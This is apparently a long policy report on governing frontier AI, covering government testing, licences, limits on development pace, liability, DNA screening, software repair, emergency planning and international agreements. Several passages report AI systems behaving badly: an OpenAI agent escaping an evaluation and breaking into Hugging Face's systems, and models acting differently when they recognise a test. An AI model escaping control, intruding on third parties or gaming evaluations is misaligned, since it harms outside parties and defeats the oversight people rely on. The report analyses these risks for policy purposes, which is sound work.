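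The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests instead that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might test models faster and more independently than a private assessment industry that has yet to form. This is persuasive while there are so few developers. A government tester has no fee to lose by failing a model and may already hold the classified knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk. But the government would have to pay enough to recruit people the same companies want to hire.

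Government staff who work inside a company can become too friendly with it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at power plants, moves them between sites partly for this reason. Rules that place government evaluators inside AI companies could also require them to rotate, and bar them from joining a company for some years after working inside it.

#### Limits on pace

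According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is the first bill to directly address the speed of development and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. CAISI could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. It could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research.

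Inputs are easier to measure than capabilities. An inspector can check how many chips a company used, but two experts may disagree over whether a model has become twice as capable. However, a limit on inputs restrains capabilities less as methods improve. If CAISI let a company double its training compute each year, and better algorithms also halved the compute needed for any given ability, the company's models would improve as much in a year as if it had quadrupled its compute with the old algorithms.

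If a rule required a person to approve each experiment and a company's AI systems proposed 10,000 a day, the approval would be meaningless. The rule would have to limit how many experiments one person may approve, or require people to understand and repeat a sample of the results. It would slow the company down, as intended, but also put it at a disadvantage against any competitor outside American jurisdiction.

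#### Liability

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party when OpenAI's agent broke into its systems. Liability can apply even if no official foresaw the danger, so it is a useful supplement to a test that might miss something. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that liability for severe harm would give the other duties in the blueprint it reviewed consequences. But the blueprint stated liability only as a principle and did not do the hard work of writing a usable standard.

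### Whether the tests can support a decision

The most direct objection to a licence, made in the *Washington Examiner* article, is that the necessary tests do not exist. Testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they cannot tell when they have tested it enough to call it safe. If they find no danger, the model may be safe, or the testers may not have thought of the right attack. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this has become more common.

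Testing a model can be dangerous. OpenAI's agent escaped during an evaluation in which safeguards were switched off so that testers could see its full abilities. Any government that tests such models needs facilities that can contain them, and would be blamed if containment failed.

The limits of current tests weaken licensing more than emergency halts. A halt relies on a positive result, which is good evidence because a model that has guided testers through a dangerous procedure has shown that it can. A licence relies on the absence of such a result, which is weaker evidence. A legislature could still require approval and state clearly what it means. The licence would confirm only that the developer had passed specified tests and had specified safeguards, and the developer would remain liable if both proved inadequate.

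The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a mandatory gate is also limited by capacity, because it binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. The law needs a rule for when the agency misses its deadlines. If models were approved automatically, dangerous ones would get through whenever the agency was busy. Automatic refusal would let an underfunded agency hold up releases across the industry. One compromise would allow release to a small number of identified users until the agency finishes its review.

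### Capture by the largest companies

Large developers know more about frontier models than any regulator and can afford to help write the rules. Critics saw an example in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. In Hashim's view, business interests had prevailed over the company's stated concern for safety, and a weak law could forestall a stronger one.

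Rules can also favour large companies by being too demanding. A developer with thousands of employees can spend $20 million on each approval, while a new competitor may not be able to. Most of these bills partly address this problem by setting high compute and revenue thresholds that exempt small companies, but the thresholds don't help a company that is just large enough to be covered.

Capture is a reason to be careful about who sets the standard. Companies have the most influence when the law has them write their own, which is why government-written standards were the first demand in the September letter to the Senate. Companies can also gain influence through money, because a developer that hires its own verifier is a customer the verifier wants to keep. Credit-rating agencies likewise wanted to keep the banks whose mortgage securities they rated before 2008. Under the July FRONTIER Act,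 a verifier would lose its licence if models it approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether verifiers were still independent. These rules are stronger than a general ban on conflicts of interest, though a verifier might reasonably expect that no catastrophe would ever test its judgement.

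### The cost of delay

A review requirement delays useful models as well as dangerous ones. If a hypothetical medical model would save 12,000 lives a year, about 1,000 people it could have saved would die during a 30-day review. The review would be worth those deaths only if it had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill a million people. That chance is at least arguable for a model that can help with pathogens, but it is probably far too high for a small improvement to an existing model, so a sensible law would give such updates a shorter review or none.

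Delay can also protect people unevenly. When a model is good at finding security flaws, a 30-day delay keeps it from defenders as well as attackers, and an attacker who has another model loses nothing. Restricted release, as with Mythos, partly solves this because the developer can supply selected organisations before the public. Someone has to choose those organisations, though, and a hospital in a poor country is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

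### An 18-month wait

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but they call its delayed start its biggest problem. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, most of its duties would begin in January 2029. For comparison, in the 18 months before December 2026, three states adopted the country's first frontier AI laws, Anthropic announced Mythos, and the White House moved from dismissing the danger to asking developers to hire auditors.

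Part of the delay is justified because the government has to write standards, consult on them and recruit evaluators, and a rushed standard could easily fail in court. The bill also gives the Commerce Secretary the power to order emergency halts almost immediately. But that power will be hard to use well if the inspections and tests that would reveal an emergency begin 18 months later.

Some parts of a law need less preparation than others. Developers could start notifying the government of large training runs and reporting incidents within weeks, since both require little more than a contact address. Access for testing could follow within a few months, because CAISI already tests models by agreement. The July FRONTIER Act set a faster schedule than the SAFE AI Act, allowing 180 days for the main regulations and a year for the first safety frameworks and audits. Only binding standards and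 licences need the longer wait, and evaluators who had spent that time inside the companies would be better able to write them.

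## Protection outside the AI companies: screening, software repair, liability and emergency plans

Even a rule that worked perfectly on American frontier developers would leave several routes to catastrophe open. People can strip the safeguards out of a model whose weights are public. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are only some months behind the best closed ones, and a developer abroad may have no staff or assets that an American court can reach. A developer's checks would also miss some disasters because nobody had thought of them. Before the failures of November 2026, testing the models that were finding security flaws would have shown that they were good at it, but not that banks and air traffic systems would break under the rush of repairs.

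*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. The paper recommends also reducing the damage a capability does once many people have it. DNA suppliers can prevent an attack by refusing dangerous orders, patched servers can withstand a cyberattack, and compensation and emergency supplies help after an attack.

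### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists usually order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Someone who wants to reconstruct or modify a virus may therefore have to buy parts of it from one of these companies, which can refuse the order.

Screening a DNA order involves two checks. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If part of the sequence matches one of these genes better than it matches anything harmless, a biologist at the company examines it. The company also checks the customer, for instance by confirming that they work at a real laboratory with a reason to study that organism. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade group, have agreed to do both, and the group says they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Companies outside the group can save money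 by skipping these checks.

Binding law mostly covers dangerous material rather than the screening of orders. Under US rules on "select agents", anyone who holds DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of certain viruses must register with the government. Exporters also need licences for some genetic material. These rules give sellers a strong reason to recognise a complete smallpox genome, but they do not require every American seller to check every order.

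The United States came closest to a general screening duty with a framework that the White House science office issued in 2024. Starting in April 2025, it required researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In October 2026, it would also have lowered the minimum length of DNA that suppliers must check from 200 letters to 50, to make dangerous sequences harder to hide in small pieces. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Because the requirement was a condition of federal funding, it never covered privately funded buyers, who could include the people who most need checking.

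Two proposals would go further. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would have the Commerce Department write screening rules for suppliers, and the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would create duties across the EU. Britain has relied on voluntary guidance since 2024.

Tests have found gaps in screening. In 2024, Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere used AI to change the sequences of 72 harmful proteins while keeping their shapes similar. Existing screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught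 about 97% of those that seemed most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic.

Even perfect sequence checks would leave gaps. Laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA, so a screening law has to cover these machines as well as mail-order DNA. Some pathogens can also be found in nature or in laboratory freezers. The expert behind the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed a customer check.

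Screening is still unusually worthwhile because it works the same way whether the buyer got advice from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. In the earlier pathway example, stricter customer checks were enough to cancel out the model's help in the laboratory.

### Repairing software before attackers arrive

Wittmann and colleagues warned suppliers and governments about the screening gap before publishing it. Computer security researchers have long followed this practice, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, the maintainers write a fix, and the public learns of both together. AI makes the practice more useful because a model can search far more code than a human team, and more urgent because attackers can run similar models.

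#### The PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws leaked before everyone was ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared attackers would strike before the repairs were finished.

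By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. This was a good result, but it doesn't show how much the warning helped. Attackers may have been slow for other reasons, and some may have got in without anyone noticing.

Releasing a fix also reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Attackers can then target websites that have not installed the fix, whose owners may not know they are at risk. A large broadcaster has engineers on call, while a village clinic may depend on a contractor who visits once a month. Automatic updates would protect the clinic, but they are also how the faulty CrowdStrike file spread in 2024. Vendors usually compromise by updating a small share of machines first and the rest some hours later. If the flaw is already public, this delay leaves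 the remaining machines exposed, so someone has to decide in advance how long a delay to accept.

#### The cryptography disclosures

A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is much harder to repair than a weakness in code. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before publishing the statement. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

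According to the statement, the public faces no immediate threat, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies will finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than planned. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

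On 2 December, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

Secrecy does less harm here than it would have with PHP, because a bank can move to post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with the old kind, whereas a website owner needs the fix itself, which reveals the flaw. But replacing the old algorithms will take years, since they are built into payment cards, industrial equipment and satellites. An eavesdropper who has already recorded encrypted messages may also be able to read them later, and no update can prevent that.

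A government that is warned first about a weakness in widely used encryption may prefer to exploit it secretly for a while, because intelligence agencies collect flaws as well as fix them. US agencies weigh disclosure against secrecy through an internal process, but outsiders cannot see most of the decisions. Other countries depend on whether Washington chooses to brief them. A law on such discoveries could set a deadline for the government to warn critical infrastructure operators and foreign partners, unless it records a reason for waiting.

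Neither case depended on such a law. The security researchers and the two companies chose to report their findings, and a less scrupulous group with a similar model could have sold them. Repair also takes people, and much of the world's shared software depends on a few volunteers, who may now receive hundreds of AI-generated reports, some of them wrong. Public money for maintainers and for hospitals' overdue updates would probably prevent more damage than another reporting duty on developers.

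### Making developers pay

Screening and software repair block particular routes to harm. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, covers harm by any route a court can trace. A company that expects to pay also has a reason to look for dangers itself. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that people feel freer to take risks when they don't bear the costs.

Under American negligence law, a victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that such care would have prevented the harm. According to the Noema essay, this makes AI developers liable only when they omit well-established precautions, which is a low standard in a field that has few of them. Under strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as blasting, a developer would pay for the harm even if it had been careful. It would therefore have a reason to invent new precautions, or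 to hold back a model that no precaution makes safe enough.

#### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and releasing its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster. The table shows how much the developer would expect to pay under strict liability.

| Damage if the disaster happens | Society's expected loss per year | Developer's expected payment per year | Share the developer bears |
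|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | 100% |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $50 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $50 million | 5% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.5% |

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster. It would save society $500 million a year on average but the developer only $25 million, so a developer that considered only its own money would not buy it. A start-up with $1 billion in assets would have even less reason to buy it.

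Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, calls such harms practically non-compensable. In the 2024 AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he gives the example of a million deaths, for which the damages would exceed any plausible insurance policy. Nobody could sue after human extinction or a disaster that destroyed the courts.

The problem can arise well below that scale. Character.AI, a chatbot company once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In December it said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. A few large judgments could exceed that amount.

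#### Punitive damages and insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages that charge developers for the expected cost of a disaster that has not happened and could not be compensated if it did. These damages would apply in cases where the developer can still pay.

For example, a model might escape its developer's control and do $10 million of damage. Experts persuade the court that one in 10,000 such escapes would have done $1 trillion of damage. The expected cost of that risk is $1 trillion ÷ 10,000, or $100 million, so the court adds $100 million to the award. The developer can afford this, and it will take the larger danger into account the next time it considers a safeguard.

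The method's weak point is the figure of one in 10,000, because a court would have no better source for it than experts whose estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe differ by large factors. Nobody would collect damages under this method if the first serious failure were the catastrophe itself. The award may also be too large under US law. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed compensation by more than a single-digit multiple, but the award in this example is ten times the compensation, and at odds of one in 1,000 it would be a hundred times. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* therefore calls for courts or legislatures to relax the limits on punitive damages and adopt strict liability.

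Insurance can also raise the amount a developer can pay. If the law required the $50 billion developer to carry $10 billion of cover, the insurer would charge more for a carelessly managed model, and the developer would pay for the risk every year rather than only after a disaster. A small company would have to buy enough cover before it could release a dangerous model. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company has little reason to insure against lawsuits it cannot lose.

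Insurers set prices from past claims, and there are almost none for AI catastrophes. The world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, have less than $1 trillion in capital between them. In late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) therefore combines three measures: strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and larger punitive damages for catastrophes that no one will insure.

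Nuclear power offers a partial model for AI liability. The operator of each large American reactor must carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Frontier developers in a similar pool would have a financial reason to watch one another. But the nuclear law caps the industry's liability, so victims or taxpayers bear any damages above the cap.

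#### The October 2026 proposals

The Trump administration has presented liability as an alternative to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law may not make them liable. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts by itself. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

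It is also unsettled whether the developer or the business that deployed the agent should pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, points out that both shape how a model behaves and that there are few precedents for dividing the blame. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that existing law is inadequate. An administration that wants liability to replace regulation would therefore need Congress to change the law first.

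Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A third party is someone outside the relationship between the developer and its customer, such as Hugging Face in the July break-in. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The victim would not have to reconstruct what happened inside the laboratory, but would still have to prove that the agent caused the damage.

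A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is narrower but harsher. It concerns hacking by AI agents and would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill includes criminal as well as civil liability and also covers operators. Executives may be more careful if they could go to prison than if only their company could lose money, and bankruptcy would not protect them from prison. The SAFE AI Act draft also contains a liability clause.

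Other bills apply product liability law to AI. The AI LEAD Act would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, among other grounds, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue. A Senate discussion draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would add a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains.

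#### A model bill for the states

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model state bill, is the most complete text on catastrophic harm. It declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models is abnormally dangerous, and it imposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, which covers 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

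The definition differs from California's in ways that change the results of the earlier test cases. It adds up deaths from one developer's models over 12 months, and the harm does not have to involve a weapon, a crime or an escape. The faulty update that grounded airlines and closed hospitals would probably qualify as a disruption of critical infrastructure. The 60 chatbot deaths would meet every requirement except the minimum number of deaths.

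The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a one-page case for the bill that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence, and that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses. The bill exempts those businesses and makes such contracts unenforceable. Developers that publish weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes that their models cause within five years. The Institute for Law & AI suggests considering a similar rule for stolen weights, or a duty to keep weights secure.

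Two parts of the model bill need more work. First, it makes every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development" liable for the whole harm, including developers whose models others distilled to make a new one. If a foreign company distilled an American model without permission and released the copy, victims might sue the American company because it would be easier to find. A court could excuse the American company only if its contribution was too remote. Second, the bill does not require insurance or provide for special punitive damages, so for the largest disasters it would have the same limit that the table shows for the $50 billion developer.

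### Emergency plans

If a catastrophe starts anyway, people need food, water, medical care and a way to communicate, whatever caused it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed as part of a defence bill in December 2022, required the federal government to assess such events and plan for them. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. It names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from the use and development of emerging technologies.

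AI falls under the last item. The wording covers both misuse and accidents and does not require any specific behavior by a model, so it includes far more causes than the state frontier laws do, though it applies only to much larger harms. Like those laws, it is a poor fit for a gradual handover of decisions to AI, because "event or incident" suggests something that happens at a specific time.

The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from the research organisation RAND. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) appeared in October 2024, about ten months after the statutory deadline. It found that human activity had been raising global catastrophic risk and would probably keep raising it over the next decade. It treated the likelihood of catastrophe from AI as highly uncertain, and concluded that AI could make nuclear war, pandemics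 and climate change more dangerous, destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and perhaps leave humans without real control of their affairs.

The finding that AI amplifies other dangers is the most practical one for emergency planners, because only part of their planning has to be specific to AI. A hospital's pandemic plan is useful whether the virus came from a bat or was made in a laboratory with a chatbot's help. The AI-specific part includes deciding who may order companies to switch off a shared model, and how ministries would communicate if fabricated voices and videos made ordinary messages unreliable.

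The Act required a strategy within 180 days of the assessment, or by around the end of April 2025. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was to add it to the government's operational plans. The strategy had to explain how the government would meet people's basic needs, work with states, companies and charities, encourage households and towns to prepare, and arrange help from allies. A national exercise was to test it within another year. FEMA does not appear to have published either the strategy or the results of an exercise. In March 2025 Trump ordered a shift of responsibility for disaster preparation towards state and local governments. These governments know their own hospitals and water systems best, but states can help each other in an emergency only if some are unharmed, and a global catastrophe might harm them all.

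The Act has no penalty for a missed deadline, and the next full assessment is due only after ten years. A stronger version would require an annual public progress report and name one official responsible for it.

### The argument for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want measures like these to become central to AI policy. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. If so, aligning models and limiting their spread cannot be enough, since some people will have models that nobody aligned. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

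They also argue that AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can change. A medicine that AI designs in a day, for example, still has to go through clinical trials. An earlier essay by two of them, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet. On this view, society will usually have time to notice problems and reform its institutions, though the reforms will have to be large.

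Critics can reply that some catastrophes leave no time to adapt. The NotPetya malware reached companies around the world within hours. A contagious pathogen might spread for weeks before anyone recognised it, and a permanent loss of control over AI would leave no chance to try again. Organisations' slow adoption of AI doesn't help here, because an attacker can use AI against a hospital that hasn't adopted it.

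That reply is a strong objection to learning by experience but a weaker one to preparing in advance. DNA screening, spare generators and stored vaccines all work in the first days of an emergency, provided somebody paid for them years earlier. The harder problem is that defences depend on the same slow organisations. Hospitals might, for example, start replacing vulnerable systems when a dangerous capability first appears in closed models, and take two years to finish. If the capability appears in open models after nine months, the hospitals are exposed for 15 months. Restricting the newest models for a while therefore complements these defences by giving organisations time to put them in place. Preparation of this kind might not help at all against a superintelligence that could defeat every human defence, so safety would depend almost entirely on prevention.

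Governments would also need to know whether they were becoming more resilient. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a country's vulnerability, its ability to cope and its ability to adapt. For example, a health ministry could measure how many days each hospital can treat patients without its computer network, then check by disconnecting a few networks for an afternoon.

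Most of these tools also reduce present harms, which makes them easier to justify to taxpayers who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe. Software repair probably has the largest everyday benefit, because criminals use the same flaws for ransomware and theft every day. Emergency plans also help in hurricanes and ordinary blackouts. Courts are already applying liability to present harms. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes an American court's decision to let a product-liability claim proceed against Character.AI over its chatbot. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries. DNA screening has the smallest everyday benefit, because attacks with synthetic pathogens are rare. The case for it rests almost entirely on preventing an event that has not yet happened, but the checks are cheap enough that even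 a small chance of such an event could justify them.

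## Agreements between states

A national law binds only developers within the state's jurisdiction, and it can't keep out harm that starts elsewhere. The NotPetya malware, for example, spread from Ukraine to other countries. A contagious pathogen would also cross borders, though more slowly.

Competition creates a second problem. Suppose two countries each have frontier developers. Without a certain safeguard, each country's developers add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would cost each country $10 trillion, or an average of $10 billion a year. Each country can remove the risk from its own developers by adopting the safeguard, at a cost of $15 billion a year.

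| Expected yearly cost | B requires the safeguard | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A requires the safeguard | $15 billion each | A: $25 billion; B: $10 billion |
| A does not | A: $10 billion; B: $25 billion | $20 billion each |

Both countries do better if both require the safeguard than if neither does. But each saves $5 billion by not requiring it, whatever the other does. An agreement would help both, provided each can tell if the other secretly stops requiring the safeguard.

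If the chance of disaster were 2 in 1,000, the safeguard would save the country that adopted it $20 billion a year, so it would be worth adopting even if no other country did. Some disputes that look like distrust between governments may therefore be disagreements about the size of the risk.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments first described the risk jointly in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit Britain held at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern and called many AI risks "inherently international in nature". It set no limits on developers. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report.

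South Korea held the next summit in May 2024. Leaders signed a declaration and a larger group of ministers signed a statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither document. The ministers were more specific than the Bletchley signatories. They described models that could help people obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight, and planned to work out thresholds at which such risks would be severe.

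The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. Its statement praised the earlier meetings' work on safety but focused on access, jobs and the environment. Britain refused to sign, partly because it thought the text said too little about national security. The United States also refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

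India held the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety".

| Summit | Endorsed by | Wording on danger |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" |
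| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | "severe risks" (ministers) |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or UK | "risks of AI to information integrity" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, including the US and China, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | "potential security aspects" |

Governments may have retreated from safety. At Bletchley they called a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent", while in New Delhi they said only that a deeper understanding of security "remains important". CSIS finds that international meetings moved towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. It notes that the hosts dropped "safety" from the summits' names and that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The danger had not fallen before this change, since Anthropic announced Mythos two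 months after the New Delhi summit.

Alternatively, the later summits may have corrected an agenda that was too narrow. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley text, and 12 endorsed the New Delhi text. A government whose hospitals lack reliable internet may reasonably care more about affordable computing than about the behaviour of models it cannot buy.

The second reading explains what governments added but not what they removed. The Bletchley Declaration already covered bias, privacy and the digital divide alongside catastrophic harm, so one text could address both. Governments more likely made the deletions because a consensus text has to leave out whatever any important signatory opposes. The United States had rejected the Paris statement but accepted the New Delhi one, which required almost nothing of its signatories.

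### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at the Seoul summit, were more demanding than any of the governments' declarations. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number eventually grew to 20, including some from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risk it could not keep below that level.

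CSIS counts these commitments among the lightest of the nine frontier AI frameworks it compared, and thinks the text probably reflects weeks of negotiation with the companies. The commitments include no penalty for breaking them. Many signatories published frameworks, but none of the 12 that SaferAI graded set a complete limit on the risk the company would accept, so outsiders cannot tell when a company should have stopped.

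The promise still had some effect. Three American states have since written safety frameworks into law, and the Seoul text was one source of those laws. A few companies already had frameworks before Seoul, and the text helped turn their practice into something legislators could expect of every company.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Both cover only non-military AI. The panel can assess evidence but cannot recommend particular policies or inspect companies, and the dialogue cannot adopt binding rules.

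The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first dialogue was due to begin in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, including the economy, human rights, child safety, and security. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

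Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's report defines AI without including the people who design and train it. This matters for law because a treaty has to bind a person, a company or a state. But Salvaggio acknowledges that the report identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed the Hugging Face break-in. According to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. It also warned that a local failure could spread across borders.

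This brief appeared about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which is fast for an international body. It gives governments without their own AI experts an assessment that neither OpenAI nor the US government wrote. But the panel has no power to demand a developer's records, so what it learns about the next incident will depend on what companies choose to share. It also lacks full political support, since the United States voted against appointing its members.

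### The network of national institutes

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 as a forum for government testers. They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the summits did.

The institutes have run joint exercises in which several countries test the same model, including in different languages and with AI agents. The main aim was to improve testing methods. If two institutes get different results from the same model, they can find out whether the prompts, the scoring or the translation caused the difference.

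This is useful because a country that accepts another's test results needs to know how those tests were done. However, the network cannot demand access to a model or delay a release. China, which makes the strongest open-weight models, is not a member, so an agreement that relied on the network would exclude it.

### The understanding between the United States and China

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety. The first talks took place that September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' argument that Washington would also learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities through such talks.

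President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold another round of talks by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) also reports no major breakthrough, but quotes a Chinese analyst who saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last.

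The governments describe the channel in different terms. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Xinhua's announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), calls it artificial intelligence. Read literally, the American term might exclude a break-in by an ordinary model. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

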